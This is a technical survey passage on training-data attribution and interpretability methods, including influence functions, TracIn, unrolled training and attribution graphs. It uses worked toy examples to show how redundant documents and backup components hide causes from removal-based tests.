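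"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" tested the factors in its influence formula on a classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 seemed to help the model recognize a test image of a 7, although some made it harder. Without the factor for training loss, the formula overestimated the influence of many images that the model already fitted well. With all the factors included, the estimates for a ten-digit version of the classifier closely matched the results of removing single images and retraining.

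Duplicating a training example can shrink the estimated influence of each copy, as a model with one parameter illustrates. Suppose $n$ copies of an example each have the loss $(1-\theta)^2/2$, and a regularization term $\theta^2/2$ pulls the parameter toward zero. The total is smallest at $\theta = n/(n+1)$. Each copy's gradient is then $-1/(n+1)$ and the total curvature is $n+1$, so the estimated drop in $\theta$ from removing one copy is $1/(n+1)^2$. This is 0.25 for a single copy and 0.0083 for one of ten, a thirtyfold reduction. The gradient shrinks by a factor of 5.5 because the model already fits the example well, and the inverse curvature shrinks by the same factor because the other nine copies hold the parameter in place.

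The derivation's assumptions don't hold for language models. Their loss isn't convex, and training usually stops before reaching a minimum, so the Hessian can have negative eigenvalues or no inverse. The usual remedy, which Zhu and Cangelosi describe, is to replace the Hessian with an approximation that has no negative eigenvalues and add a small constant, the damping term, to make it invertible. The matrix also has a row and a column for every parameter, so it is too large to store. EK-FAC therefore approximates it one layer at a time, while TRAK uses a random projection to compress each gradient to a few thousand numbers.

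### Ten documents that state one fact

Even when computed exactly, an influence function gives only a first-order estimate of how changing the training data would affect the model. It takes the slope at the current training set and extrapolates linearly, but the actual effect is nonlinear when training examples are redundant.

Suppose $n$ documents say that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, and a model's chance of correctly naming her birthplace is $1 - 2^{-n}$. One document gives a chance of 0.5, two give 0.75 and ten give 0.999. Removing one of the ten lowers the chance by $2^{-9} - 2^{-10}$, or about 0.001, while removing all ten lowers it by 0.999.

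The influence of one document is the slope of $1 - 2^{-n}$ when the document's weight can vary continuously. That slope is $2^{-n} \ln 2$, or about 0.0007 at $n = 10$, which is a fair estimate of the true effect of removing one document, 0.001. But the standard way to estimate the effect of a group is to add up its members' influences, which gives about 0.007 for the ten documents. The true effect of removing all ten is almost 150 times as large.

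The slope at ten documents carries almost no information about the steep part of the curve near zero, where most of the learning happened. Computing the influence more accurately wouldn't help, because the slope is already exact. The small scores are also hard to distinguish from other small effects. An unrelated document that happens to shift the answer's probability by 0.002 will rank above all ten documents that state the fact.

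### Estimating the effect of a group

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) noted in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* that removing one point from a cluster might hardly change the model, while removing the whole cluster might change it a great deal. To see how much this matters in practice, they trained logistic regression models on five datasets, built 1,700 groups of examples from each, and retrained without each group. The groups ranged from 0.25% to 25% of the data, and many contained similar examples, such as clusters or examples that shared a feature.

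The summed influences usually underestimated the actual effects, often by a lot, but they ranked the groups in nearly the right order, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. So for simple models, adding up influences can show which of several large groups matters most, even when the estimated effect sizes are badly wrong.

Their theory explains when this could fail. For $k$ identical copies of one example, a more accurate estimate (the Newton approximation, which recalculates the curvature after the removal) equals the summed influence multiplied by

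$$\frac{1}{1 - kc}$$

where $c$ is the share of the curvature that one copy supplies in its own direction. In the one-parameter model with ten copies, $c$ is $1/11$. Removing one copy multiplies its influence by only 1.1. Removing five multiplies their summed influence by 1.8, and removing all ten multiplies it by 11, which turns 0.083 into the correct answer of 0.909.

The correction is largest when few of the remaining examples resemble those removed. Removing every document for one fact leaves few similar examples, so the summed influence is least reliable in the case that matters most for redundancy. Koh and colleagues also constructed data where the correction varied so much between groups that the estimated and actual effects were only weakly correlated.

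Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, added the second-order term of the approximation, which includes interactions between examples in the group. This term is on the order of $1/n^2$ for one example among $n$, which is small enough to ignore, but it grows to $m^2/n^2$ for a group of $m$ examples. When they removed half the images from the training set of a logistic regression model of handwritten digits, the added term improved the correlation between estimated and true effects by more than 55%.

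The second-order estimate can still be far too low when documents are highly redundant. In the Curie example, it is about 0.03 for all ten documents, compared with 0.007 at first order and a true effect of 0.999. The estimate needs ten terms to reach 90% of the true effect. Basu and colleagues also found that neither the first-order nor the second-order method gave good estimates for deep networks. Both methods also require the researcher to choose a group in advance, so finding the group remains a separate problem.

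### Documents the model has already learned

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, shrinks the scores of redundant documents further, because its gradient carries the factor $1 - p$ and $p$, the probability of the right token, is already high. Yu and colleagues isolate the factor by comparing cross-entropy with another loss, the negative log-odds:

$$L_{\text{odds}} = -\log\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \nabla L_{\text{CE}} = (1 - p)\,\nabla L_{\text{odds}}$$

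The two gradients point in the same direction, but only the cross-entropy gradient has to vanish as the model becomes certain. If the model has learned from ten documents to predict "Warsaw" after "Marie Curie was born in", then "Warsaw" may contribute almost nothing to any document's score, even though it is the word that matters for the fact. Words the model still predicts poorly contribute more, even if they are irrelevant to the query.

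A model trained with cross-entropy learns little from another look at a sentence it already predicts, so a small gradient correctly reflects how little would change if that document were given slightly more weight now. But it is a poor guide to which documents the model learned the fact from. Replacing cross-entropy with log-odds fixes a numerical problem and also changes what is being measured, because a document then gets credit for the direction in which it pushes the model, regardless of how much the model still has to learn from it.

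### The Controlled Attribution Benchmark

Yu and colleagues built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark to find out why attribution methods fail when multiple documents state the same fact. In its main task, a 4-billion-parameter language model learns what made-up functions return. For example, a function might return the same new symbol for every input. Different documents teach this in different formats, such as a tutorial, a test file or a reference page.

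The researchers then ask about each function in a format that none of its documents use. If $N$ documents teach the fact, the researchers check what share of those documents are among the $N$ with the highest scores. The table gives the average share for 50 facts. Random ranking would give 0.02 at every $N$.

| Method | 1 document | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
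| TRAK with a wider projection | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| EK-FAC with log-odds and only the top ten tokens | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Gradient similarity with log-odds and only the top ten tokens | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Much of TRAK's decline is estimator error. The standard version compresses each gradient from about 130 million numbers to 4,000. Keeping about 127,000 numbers raised its recall at 50 documents from 0.07 to 0.51 with the same model and documents. Removing TRAK's version of the $1 - p$ factor made almost no difference at the standard width of 4,000.

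For EK-FAC and plain gradient similarity, the loss was the main problem. Switching to log-odds while still scoring every token raised average recall over the five columns from 0.59 to 1.00 for EK-FAC and from 0.07 to 0.99 for gradient similarity. Keeping only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document mattered more when Yu and colleagues added distractors, short documents that copied the format of the question but described a different function. With distractors, EK-FAC's average recall was 0.06 with its standard scoring, 0.18 with log-odds alone and 1.00 with both changes.

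So the gradients contained enough information to identify all 50 documents, but the standard scores obscured it. The documents may still have been redundant, because the benchmark counts a document as correct if it teaches the fact, whether or not removing it would change the answer. If 50 documents overdetermine an answer, a method that computed every leave-one-out effect perfectly would give all of them scores near zero and might do badly on this benchmark.

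Some of the decline may come from how often the model saw each document, rather than from the number of documents. Yu and colleagues kept the total amount of training roughly constant, so the model saw each document 200 times when there was one per fact but only four times when there were 50. The repairs are also incomplete on a harder task, where the model learns made-up rules for sorting objects. EK-FAC's average recall on this task rose only from 0.19 to 0.55, while BM25, a simple search method that matches words, found every document.

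A second experiment gives more direct evidence of true redundancy. Yu and colleagues used a set of about 1.56 million training examples, with labels marking which examples state each fact, and chose 50 facts that a smaller language model got wrong before training on this set and right afterward. Removing all 11,522 examples that stated these facts and retraining lowered accuracy on the 50 facts by only 9 percentage points, from about 86%.

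Something other than the marked examples must have been enough to support most of the answers. The annotations may have missed some relevant examples, or the model may have guessed from related facts. It may also have learned some answers in earlier training but needed examples of the question format to produce them. The marked examples were mostly replaceable even as a group, so testing them one at a time could hardly have shown an effect.

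Removing the same number of examples chosen by EK-FAC with log-odds lowered accuracy by 44 points, although they included only 27% of the marked examples. With the standard loss, the drop was 30 points. Using log-odds therefore also helps find groups of examples whose removal matters, not just documents that state the fact. But the removal also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same type by 15 points, which suggests that some of the chosen examples taught the model how to answer that type of question. Answering requires both the fact and a way to express it, and in this case the evidence for the fact was easier to replace.

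### Images that no single source explains

In *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, Dai and Gifford (2024) found a way to remove a source of training data exactly without retraining. They worked with diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image in many small steps. They trained a group of these models, usually 22, and averaged their outputs at each step. Each source went to a different combination of models. To remove a source, they switched off every model trained on it and generated the image again from the same noise.

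The combinations of models are all the same size, so when one source is removed, every other source still has at least one model that saw it. Twenty-two models have over 700,000 combinations of 11, so a small group is enough to test a very large number of sources individually. Most of the models saw about half the data. Removing one source therefore switched off about half the group, and some of the change in an image could come from averaging fewer models.

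For each generated image, Dai and Gifford measured the largest change that removing any single source could produce. Across 23 groups of models, with training sets from 256 to 162,770 images, this maximum shrank as the training set grew. In one case with 8,192 handwritten digits, removing a training image that looked almost identical to the generated one made no visible difference. They extrapolated that with 100 million training images, the largest change would be very hard to see.

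Researchers called a generated image unattributable if removing any single source of training data left it exactly the same. They trained 20 models on images of digits whose pixels were all either black or white. They divided about 60,000 training digits into 190 sources, so removing one source took away more than 300 digits. Of 3,731 generated digits, 14 stayed identical whichever source was removed. However, each source was used to train only about two of the 20 models, which makes an unchanged result more likely than if it had been used to train half of them.

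Dai and Gifford argue that when an image is unattributable, showing that the model produces it without a particular source refutes any claim that the source was responsible. This is the but-for test, and it fails here for the same reason as with the two rocks. The argument matters for copyright because they suggest that a model doesn't need access to any particular work to produce an unattributable image. It might still need access to at least one of several similar works.

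The shrinking effects could also occur without redundancy. In a large training set, each source might contribute a very small amount, and these amounts might add up. Removing several sources at once and comparing the joint effect with the sum of their separate effects would help distinguish these explanations. Dai and Gifford acknowledge that they didn't test joint removals.

### What "without this example" can mean

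Attribution methods often give different results about which examples matter. Li and colleagues argue that the methods may be estimating different quantities, although researchers tend to assume that at least one method is inaccurate. In Li and colleagues' framework, an influence score depends on three choices: which behavior to measure, what to change about the example, and what kind of training follows the change. They distinguish a mismatch between these choices from approximation error, which is inaccuracy in estimating one fixed quantity.

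They also tested the distinction on the simple image classifier they had used to compare reweighting with removal. One calculation took a single gradient step on an example. The other changed the example's weight very slightly and found the new minimum, which is what the influence function describes. The two calculations produced nearly uncorrelated rankings of the training examples, even though neither had meaningful approximation error. Taking five steps instead of one made little difference. Changing the measured behavior from the query's loss to the score of one class also changed the ranking.

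The choice greatly affects the results for duplicates. The table gives the size of the effect on $\theta$ under four versions of the question in the one-parameter model, where $\theta$ is 0.5 after training on one copy of the example and 0.909 after training on ten.

| What happens to the example | If it is the only copy | If it is one of ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| The model takes one gradient step on it, with step size 1 | 0.5 | 0.091 |
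| Its weight falls slightly and the model reoptimizes (influence function, scaled to full removal) | 0.25 | 0.0083 |
| It disappears and the model retrains | 0.5 | 0.0091 |
| Every copy disappears and the model retrains | 0.5 | 0.909 |

With a single gradient step, an example with nine copies gets about a fifth of the score of a unique one. The score is lower only because the model already fits duplicates well. With reoptimization, the other copies also keep the parameter near its original value, which reduces the score to a thirtieth of the unique example's. Full retraining without the example reduces it to a fifty-fifth. More accurate estimates of the leave-one-out effect therefore give each duplicate less credit relative to a unique example.

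In the last column, the difference between 0.0083 and 0.0091 is approximation error, which a better estimator could remove. The much larger gap between 0.0091 and 0.909 exists because 0.0091 is for judging whether deleting one document would protect a secret, while 0.909 is for judging whether the model learned the secret from this set of documents.

Some methods add up one-step scores from several points during training. They can credit redundant documents for their effect before the model had learned the fact, but that credit then depends on the order of the training data.

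### Scores designed for overlapping examples

Two recent proposals try to account for shared information directly. In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) argue that adding up the influences of individual examples counts the information in near-duplicates several times. They instead score a set of examples by how much more uncertain the model would be about the query if that set were removed from the training data. A trained network has fixed parameters and no such uncertainty, so they approximate the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a range of plausible outputs for each input.

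Suppose ten identical examples are relevant to the query, and each acts as a measurement whose noise variance equals the initial variance. With $m$ copies, the remaining variance is $1/(1+m)$ of the original. Withholding one of the ten loses $\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{11}{10}$, or 0.048 nats (a unit of information), while withholding all ten loses $\frac{1}{2}\ln 11$, or 1.2 nats. The set's score therefore reflects its joint importance, but a single copy still scores very low, as it does in any test that removes one example from a full training set.

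Searching all possible sets is impractical, so Tailor and colleagues switch to a related score, the information gained by training on the chosen examples alone. This resembles denoising because it adds examples instead of removing them. With this score, one copy gets 0.35 nats instead of 0.048. Their method repeatedly adds the example that most reduces the remaining uncertainty. After the first copy, a second would add only 0.2 nats, so the method next picks a different document that adds 0.25. Because additional examples bring diminishing returns, the resulting set is guaranteed to gain at least 63% as much information as the best set of the same size.

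The resulting list is more varied, but it has the same weakness as a greedy search for circuits. It may include one arbitrarily chosen document out of ten equivalent ones and leave out the other nine. That is enough for a reader who wants a short explanation of an answer, but not for someone who needs to find and delete every document that reveals a piece of information.

The justification for replacing one score with the other is also weakest when the examples are highly redundant. Tailor and colleagues prove that the two scores agree when the measurements are very noisy, but in that case both reduce to a plain sum over the examples, so the contributions of duplicates no longer overlap. The uncertainty in their approximation also depends on the examples' inputs but not their labels, so a document that answers a question correctly and one that answers it incorrectly could get the same score.

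Yang, Gu and Sun (2025) observe in *Integrated Influence* that an example contributes some unique information and some that it shares with other examples. Leave-one-out removes only the unique part. They illustrate this with a curve fitted through a set of points. Removing one point leaves the curve unchanged because the neighboring points already determine its shape. The influence function also assigns that point no influence on a nearby prediction. For squared error, they show that the influence function in effect compares each example's target with the model's prediction for it, so any example that the model fits perfectly gets a score of zero.

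An alternative method compares the real training set with an uninformative baseline that has the same inputs but different targets. It moves all the targets gradually from the baseline to their real values, retrains the model at several points along the way, and adds up the effect of each example's changes. This applies the idea of integrated gradients to training data. Because the targets of all the duplicates change together, unchanged copies can't hide the effect of changing one of them.

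In the one-parameter model, the parameter rises steadily from 0 to 0.909 as the ten targets move from a baseline of 0 to their real value of 1, and each copy gets a score of 0.091. The scores add up to the full effect of the group, unlike those from influence functions or leave-one-out. But like integrated gradients on an OR gate, they don't reveal redundancy. Ten unrelated examples that each added 0.091 would get the same scores, although removing one of those would lower the parameter by 0.091 instead of 0.0091.

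The method also takes several training runs, and its results depend on the baseline. Yang and colleagues use an unlearning procedure to choose the baseline for ordinary prediction tasks, where each example has a separate label. In a language model, the targets are the words of the documents. A neutral version of "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" would have to replace the last word, and the document's score could depend on whether the replacement is "Paris" or a random word.

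## Tracing the process that produced the behavior

Influence functions and ordinary ablation both measure what would have happened if something had been different. Someone who saw Suzy's rock hit the bottle knows who broke it without that information. Researchers can similarly record the training steps and computation that actually took place, and work out what each document or component contributed at the time. This lets them distinguish a cause from a backup that never acted, but it also leads them to credit contributions that made no difference in the end.

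### Dependence and production

Hall argues in *Two Concepts of Causation* that the word "cause" covers two relations. One is dependence, which the but-for test detects. The other is production, in which one event helps bring about another. The two usually occur together, but not in cases of preemption. Suzy's throw produces the shattering, although the shattering doesn't depend on it.

Dependence can also occur without production. In Hall's example, Suzy is a bomber pilot and Billy is her escort. Billy is hundreds of miles from her when he shoots down an enemy fighter that would otherwise have shot her down, and she bombs her target. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, but no chain of events runs from his shot to her plane. Hall calls this double prevention, because Billy prevents something that would have prevented the bombing. He explains Bennett's forest fire the same way. The April rain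 prevented a May fire that would have used up the fuel, so the June fire depended on the rain even though the rain did not help produce it.

The S-Inhibition heads in the indirect object identification (IOI) task are close to a case of double prevention. They stop the Name Mover heads from copying the wrong name, which would have competed with the right one. The model's answer therefore depends on the S-Inhibition heads, although other heads write it.

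Hall thinks production is transitive, runs through an unbroken chain of intermediate events, and is determined by the process itself and the laws of nature, regardless of what else happens nearby. Dependence has none of these features. He is more confident of this distinction than of his own analysis of production. That analysis identifies production by matching a process to one in simpler surroundings, where the earlier events were enough for the effect with nothing else happening.

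Running a circuit with the rest of the model switched off is a similar test, but Hall's analysis also requires the simpler process to match the actual one. The isolated three-connection circuit would fail that requirement, because head 10.7 seems to push the output toward the right name there but pushes it away from that name in the full model. The circuit's success is therefore poor evidence that the same process produced the full model's answer.

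### What a transformer might conserve

A theory of causation as production must explain what passes from cause to effect. The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed that a cause transfers a conserved quantity, as one billiard ball transfers momentum to another. Mueller considers this an appealing alternative to counterfactual theories. He suggests that in a network that carries a state vector from one word to the next, the quantity could be related to that vector, and causes would be components that write to it or erase from it. He leaves open what the quantity might be in a transformer.

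The residual stream is the natural candidate, since whatever a component writes stays in the sum until the end. But information in a transformer isn't conserved the way momentum is. When a head copies "Warsaw" from an earlier position, that position keeps it, and a second head can copy it again. A later component can cancel what an earlier one wrote, and MLP layers produce outputs quite different in size from their inputs. A researcher can therefore track what each component added to the stream, but no conserved quantity passes from causes to effects.

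Mueller nevertheless keeps counterfactual theories because counterfactuals are easy to test in a network. Philosophers also haven't produced a finished replacement. In *Metaphysics of Causation*, Kistler (2025) surveys the main accounts, including process theories, and concludes that none gives a complete reductive analysis of causation.

In practice, methods that trace processes rely on something weaker than conservation. They divide a total, such as a logit or the fall in a loss, into contributions that add up to it, but large contributions can cancel each other.

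### Crediting each training step

TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, does this for training. As the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) explains, earlier methods defined influence by changes to the training set, while TracIn keeps the training set fixed and follows the model through time. In its ideal form, each step uses one example, and that example gets credit for however much the step lowers the loss on the query $q$:

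$$\text{TracIn}_{\text{ideal}}(z, q) = \sum_{t:\, z_t = z} \left[L(q, \theta_t) - L(q, \theta_{t+1})\right]$$

The scores of all the examples add up to the total fall in the query's loss over training. The usual version replaces each difference in loss with its first-order estimate, $\eta_t \nabla L(q, \theta_t) \cdot \nabla L(z, \theta_t)$, the same product of gradients that describes a single training step.

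Garima and colleagues prefer this approach partly because leave-one-out fails when the training set contains copies of an example.

A small invented case shows the difference. A model has one parameter $\theta$, and its probability of the right answer is $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. It starts at $\theta = 0$ and is trained twice on the same example, with cross-entropy loss and a learning rate of 4, so each step raises $\theta$ by $4(1-p)$. The query is the example itself.

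| | First sight | Second sight |
|---|---|---|
| Change in $\theta$ | 0 to 2 | 2 to 2.48 |
| Fall in the loss (ideal TracIn) | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| First-order TracIn term | 1.0 | 0.06 |
| Final $\theta$ if this sight is removed and training rerun | 2 | 2 |
| Resulting rise in the final loss | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing either sight leaves a model that takes one step from 0 to 2, so the two retrained models are identical and leave-one-out can't tell the sights apart. TracIn can, because the first sight produced most of the learning. The first sight preempts the second by coming earlier, since the second would have produced the larger step if the first had not already done so. The preemption is incomplete because the second sight still raises $p$ from 0.88 to 0.92.

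We can also distinguish the two updates by removing one and holding the other at its actual size. If we remove the first, the second keeps its size of 0.48 and $p$ ends at 0.62. If we remove the second, $p$ ends at 0.88.

The high learning rate exaggerates the contrast. At a rate of 0.1, the TracIn terms would be 0.025 and 0.024, so the two copies would share the credit almost equally, and a clear difference between early and late copies would appear only after many steps. The high rate is also why the first-order term, 1.0, is far above the true fall in loss, 0.57. The estimate is much more accurate with ordinary step sizes. For a classifier of handwritten digits, Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the estimated and actual changes in loss at each step.

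### What the practical version of TracIn loses

Replaying every step takes too much compute for a large model, so researchers usually compute TracIn from a few saved checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they multiply the gradients of the example and the query, and they add up the results. This method assumes that training uses every example once between checkpoints, and it evaluates all those examples at the same parameters. Two copies of a document therefore get the same score, regardless of which came first. In the toy case, with one checkpoint saved at the end, each copy would get a score of 0.024. Together, the two scores would account for less than a tenth of the actual fall in the loss.

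Garima and colleagues see some benefit in ignoring the order of the training examples, because another training run would use a different one. That is reasonable for estimating how useful a document tends to be, but it discards the evidence needed to tell which copy this particular model learned from. They also point out that the checkpoint version can score an example that was never in the training set, as if the model had seen it at each checkpoint. Such an example can't have produced any of the model's behavior, so the checkpoint score no longer measures what produced it.

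The choice of checkpoints also matters. When Garima and colleagues looked for mislabeled photographs, they picked out more deer and frogs with an early checkpoint and more trucks with a later one, probably because the model learned these classes at different times. On the digits, one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the final one did, as the loss had flattened by the end and the gradients were small.

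Even the ideal version gives credit for learning that didn't last. Suppose one document teaches the model that Curie was born in Warsaw, later training on other subjects wipes this out completely, and a second document teaches it again. If each document lowers the loss by 0.57, both get 0.57 and the training in between gets $-0.57$. The total is correct, but the first document had no effect on the model's final answer. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that TracIn also overestimates the influence of some outlying examples because their gradients are so large.

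### Unrolled training

Unrolled methods also follow the steps of training, but they use them to answer a but-for question. They reduce an example's weight slightly at the step where the model used it, then calculate how the change passes through every later step. If the example has gradient $g_k$ at step $k$, in a batch of size $B$, its effect on the final parameters is approximately

$$\frac{\eta_k}{B}\,(I - \eta_{T-1} H_{T-1}) \cdots (I - \eta_{k+1} H_{k+1})\, g_k$$

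where $T$ is the number of steps and $H_j$ is the Hessian of the batch at step $j$. Each factor describes how one later step shrinks or enlarges the change. If later batches teach the same thing, the curvature in that direction is high and the change shrinks.

The toy case has only one later step. Its factor is 0.58, so the second sight compensates for 42% of a slight reduction in the first. The formula gives effects on $\theta$ of 1.16 for the first sight and 0.48 for the second, but removing either one actually changes $\theta$ by 0.48. When the first sight is removed entirely, the second compensates for 76% of the loss, more than the linear estimate allows for. The first sight's higher score therefore overstates the effect of removing it, even though ranking it higher happens to agree with the order of production.

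Li and colleagues group TracIn with unrolled methods because both combine information from throughout training. The two approaches can still treat redundancy in opposite ways. TracIn credits an early document for what the model learned from it, while an exact unrolled method would remove that credit if the model could have learned the same thing from later documents.

Exact unrolling requires the parameters from every step. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, report that the largest model anyone had exactly unrolled, to their knowledge, had 300,000 parameters. Their approximation, called SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. A change made before a segment of $K$ steps then shrinks, in a direction with curvature $\sigma$, by a factor of

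$$e^{-\eta K \sigma}$$

If $\eta K \sigma$ is 3, only 5% of it survives. Bae and colleagues describe this as the model forgetting what it had learned in high-curvature directions. Within a single segment, their formula behaves much like an influence function with a damping term of $1/(\eta K)$, which researchers otherwise have to choose by hand.

With six checkpoints, SOURCE takes about six times as much computation as an influence function. Bae and colleagues tested it on models with up to 120 million parameters by retraining on random halves of the data and comparing the results with each method's predictions. Using checkpoints from a single training run, SOURCE predicted the results better than the other methods. Its advantage was clearest for models that had stopped training early or trained on two datasets in sequence. For the early-stopped models, TracIn also did better than influence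 functions, which assume that training has finished.

These tests measure how accurately a method predicts the results of retraining, so they can't show which of several redundant documents the model learned from. All the methods did much worse at predicting the effect of removing a single example. Because SOURCE averages over where an example might fall within a segment, it can't distinguish an early copy from a later one in the same segment.

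A method called Hydra, unrelated to the Hydra effect, holds later updates fixed by setting all the Hessians to zero, so each change reaches the end of training without shrinking. In the toy case, this would give 2 and 0.48, the actual sizes of the two updates. Bae and colleagues found that an accurate Hessian was important for predicting the results of retraining, which makes sense because in real retraining, later updates respond to earlier changes.

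### When the model sees an example

An influence function gives identical documents identical scores wherever they appear in training. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) instead measures the effect of removing an example from the step where the model used it, with the rest of the sequence unchanged. The paper derives an approximation that starts with the example's own update and subtracts a term for every later example with a similar gradient. A document about quantum computing therefore loses more influence the more documents on the subject follow it.

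For Pythia-410M trained on 1% of the Pile, a large text collection, this method gave an average influence that started high, very soon fell and stayed low for a long stretch, then rose gradually to a high level near the end. A second experiment supports the idea that timing matters. Choosing training batches carefully only at the very start, for less than 4% of training, gave about half the benefit of doing so throughout. Choosing them carefully only in the early and late periods, together less than half of training, gave about the full benefit.

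Redundancy could explain part of the low middle period, since later examples can replace what a middle one taught. But the curve averages over batches of all kinds, so changes in the learning rate or the size of the gradients could also contribute. A low value also doesn't mean the model learned little from those examples, because the measure is still a removal test. These experiments varied when the model sees an example but not how often, so they don't show whether a late copy that adds little to learning still helps the model memorize the wording.

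### Reading a component's contribution directly

For components, the simplest way to trace production is direct logit attribution. It requires no intervention. The final residual stream is a sum of component outputs, and if the normalization factor keeps its actual value, the step from the stream to the logits is linear. As Rushing and Nanda write it, the logit of the right token is

$$\text{logit} = \sum_i w \cdot C_i + b$$

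where $C_i$ is the output of component $i$, $w$ is the direction that raises this token's logit, and $b$ is a constant. Each product $w \cdot C_i$ is the component's direct effect. If both heads in the Curie case write "Warsaw", both get credit. If one is a silent backup, it gets none.

Path patching, the experiment that identified the Name Movers, measures a similar quantity. It changes only what a component sends along a chosen path and keeps the other heads frozen at their saved outputs. The path can end at the output or at another component. Mueller recommends treating everything on such a path as one cause, because effects that combine separate paths may not be transitive.

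A backup head responds to the main head's removal only through changes in its own inputs, so freezing the backup head at its saved output stops it from responding. The experimenter also has to freeze the normalization factor, or rescaling will still hide part of the effect of removing the main head.

The table compares ordinary ablation with freezing for four invented cases. In each case, the first head comes before the second. The numbers are changes in the score for "Warsaw" when the first head is ablated.

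| What the heads do in the original run | Later head free to respond | Later head frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Both write 4 independently | −4 | −4 |
| The first writes 4; the second is silent but would replace it | 0 | −4 |
| The first writes 4; the second cancels it by writing −4 | 0 | −4 |
| The first passes on "Curie"; the second uses this to write 4 | −4 | 0 |

Freezing corrects the result for the silent backup, but it gives the first head the same credit when the second head cancels the first head's contribution. Like the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, it can't distinguish these two cases. They can be distinguished by the second head's output, which is 0 when it is a silent backup and −4 when it cancels the first head's contribution.

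Frozen measurements are also a poor guide to what would happen if someone actually switched the head off. In both middle rows, the score wouldn't change. Someone who wants to stop a model from saying "Warsaw" needs to know that, and a direct effect of 4 would mislead them.

The last row shows the problem with early components. Many of them work by supplying information to later ones, so they have little direct effect even when the answer depends on them completely. Ahmad and colleagues note that direct logit attribution becomes less reliable with distance from the output, and they say this is why earlier studies found compensating components only in late layers. If that is right, self-repair may appear concentrated near the end of models partly because of how researchers measured it.

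### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs extend this approach to earlier steps. *Circuit Tracing* (Anthropic, 2025) introduced them to describe how a language model processes one prompt. The method replaces the MLP layers with transcoders, networks trained to imitate an MLP layer's output using a few active features that are easier to interpret. Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to several later layers.

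Transcoders imitate imperfectly, so researchers add an error term at each place to make up the difference. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the result as a local replacement model, which behaves exactly like the original but only on the given input. Researchers then freeze the attention patterns and the denominators of the normalization layers at their actual values. This removes the remaining nonlinearities between features, so the contribution of one feature to another is a simple product, which *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) writes as

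$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is how active the source feature was, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total strength of the connections from it to the target. An early feature can now get credit through a chain of such links. In the last row of the table, the graph could connect the information about Curie to "Warsaw", provided the second head moved that information and did not merely change which positions it attended to.

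Backups don't obscure these links, because the graph records only what was active. The backup heads in GPT-2 small take over by changing where they attend, and freezing the attention patterns prevents this. But with the patterns frozen, the graph shows what information a head moved but not why it attended where it did. It therefore leaves out the main function of the S-Inhibition heads, which is to influence where other heads attend.

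*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns in terms of pairs of interacting features and adds this information to attribution graphs. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library for building these graphs, still freezes attention and lists attention attribution as an important next step. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* presents a method that uses neither a replacement model nor patching. It finds the signals responsible for each head's attention from a single run of the original model. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) earlier traced such signals through GPT-2 on the IOI task and found redundant paths, so tracing can reveal redundancy that removing one component at a time would hide.

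It can't reveal every kind, however. The OR gate described earlier, $\min(1, A_1 + A_2)$, can also be built as

$$y = 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - A_1 - A_2)$$

The second term is a neuron that lowers the response unless something keeps it off, which either input can do alone. When both inputs are active, the neuron is off. If a transcoder represents the neuron as a feature, that feature is inactive, so the graph has no node for it. Neither input then receives attribution for keeping the neuron off, and the response of 1 appears to come from a constant. This is double prevention with a redundant preventer, so a record of production misses both causes, as single ablations do.

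### Errors in the replacement model

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so its value depends on how closely that model works like the original. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) separates two standards. Reconstruction is how well a transcoder reproduces the output of the MLP layer it replaces. Replacement is how well the whole replacement model reproduces the original's predictions, and the paper adds that a disturbance should affect both models in the same way. A transcoder can reconstruct its layer's output well while small errors accumulate across layers.

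Transcoders are usually trained to minimize reconstruction error, which is an easier standard than replacement quality. *CLT-Forge* uses reconstruction error as a stand-in for replacement quality because optimizing replacement directly gave unstable and noisy results. In image models, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that performance stayed close to the original when transcoders replaced only late layers, but fell when they replaced every layer at every position. Early layers were harder to replace, and direct logit attribution also gives misleading results for those layers.

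The error terms make the replacement model match the original on the prompt under study, but they don't explain the part of the computation they stand for. They also apply only to that prompt, so the replacement model may respond to an ablation differently from the original.

Transcoders are trained to use few features, so a transcoder may combine two redundant neurons into a single feature. The graph would then show one cause where the model has two, and a researcher who relied on the graph and disabled one of the neurons would find that the model still gave the same answer. This may not happen often, because *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* finds that many transcoder features are essentially single neurons. Ablating the corresponding parts of the original model, separately and together, would show whether it had happened in a given case.

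## Intervening on several causes together

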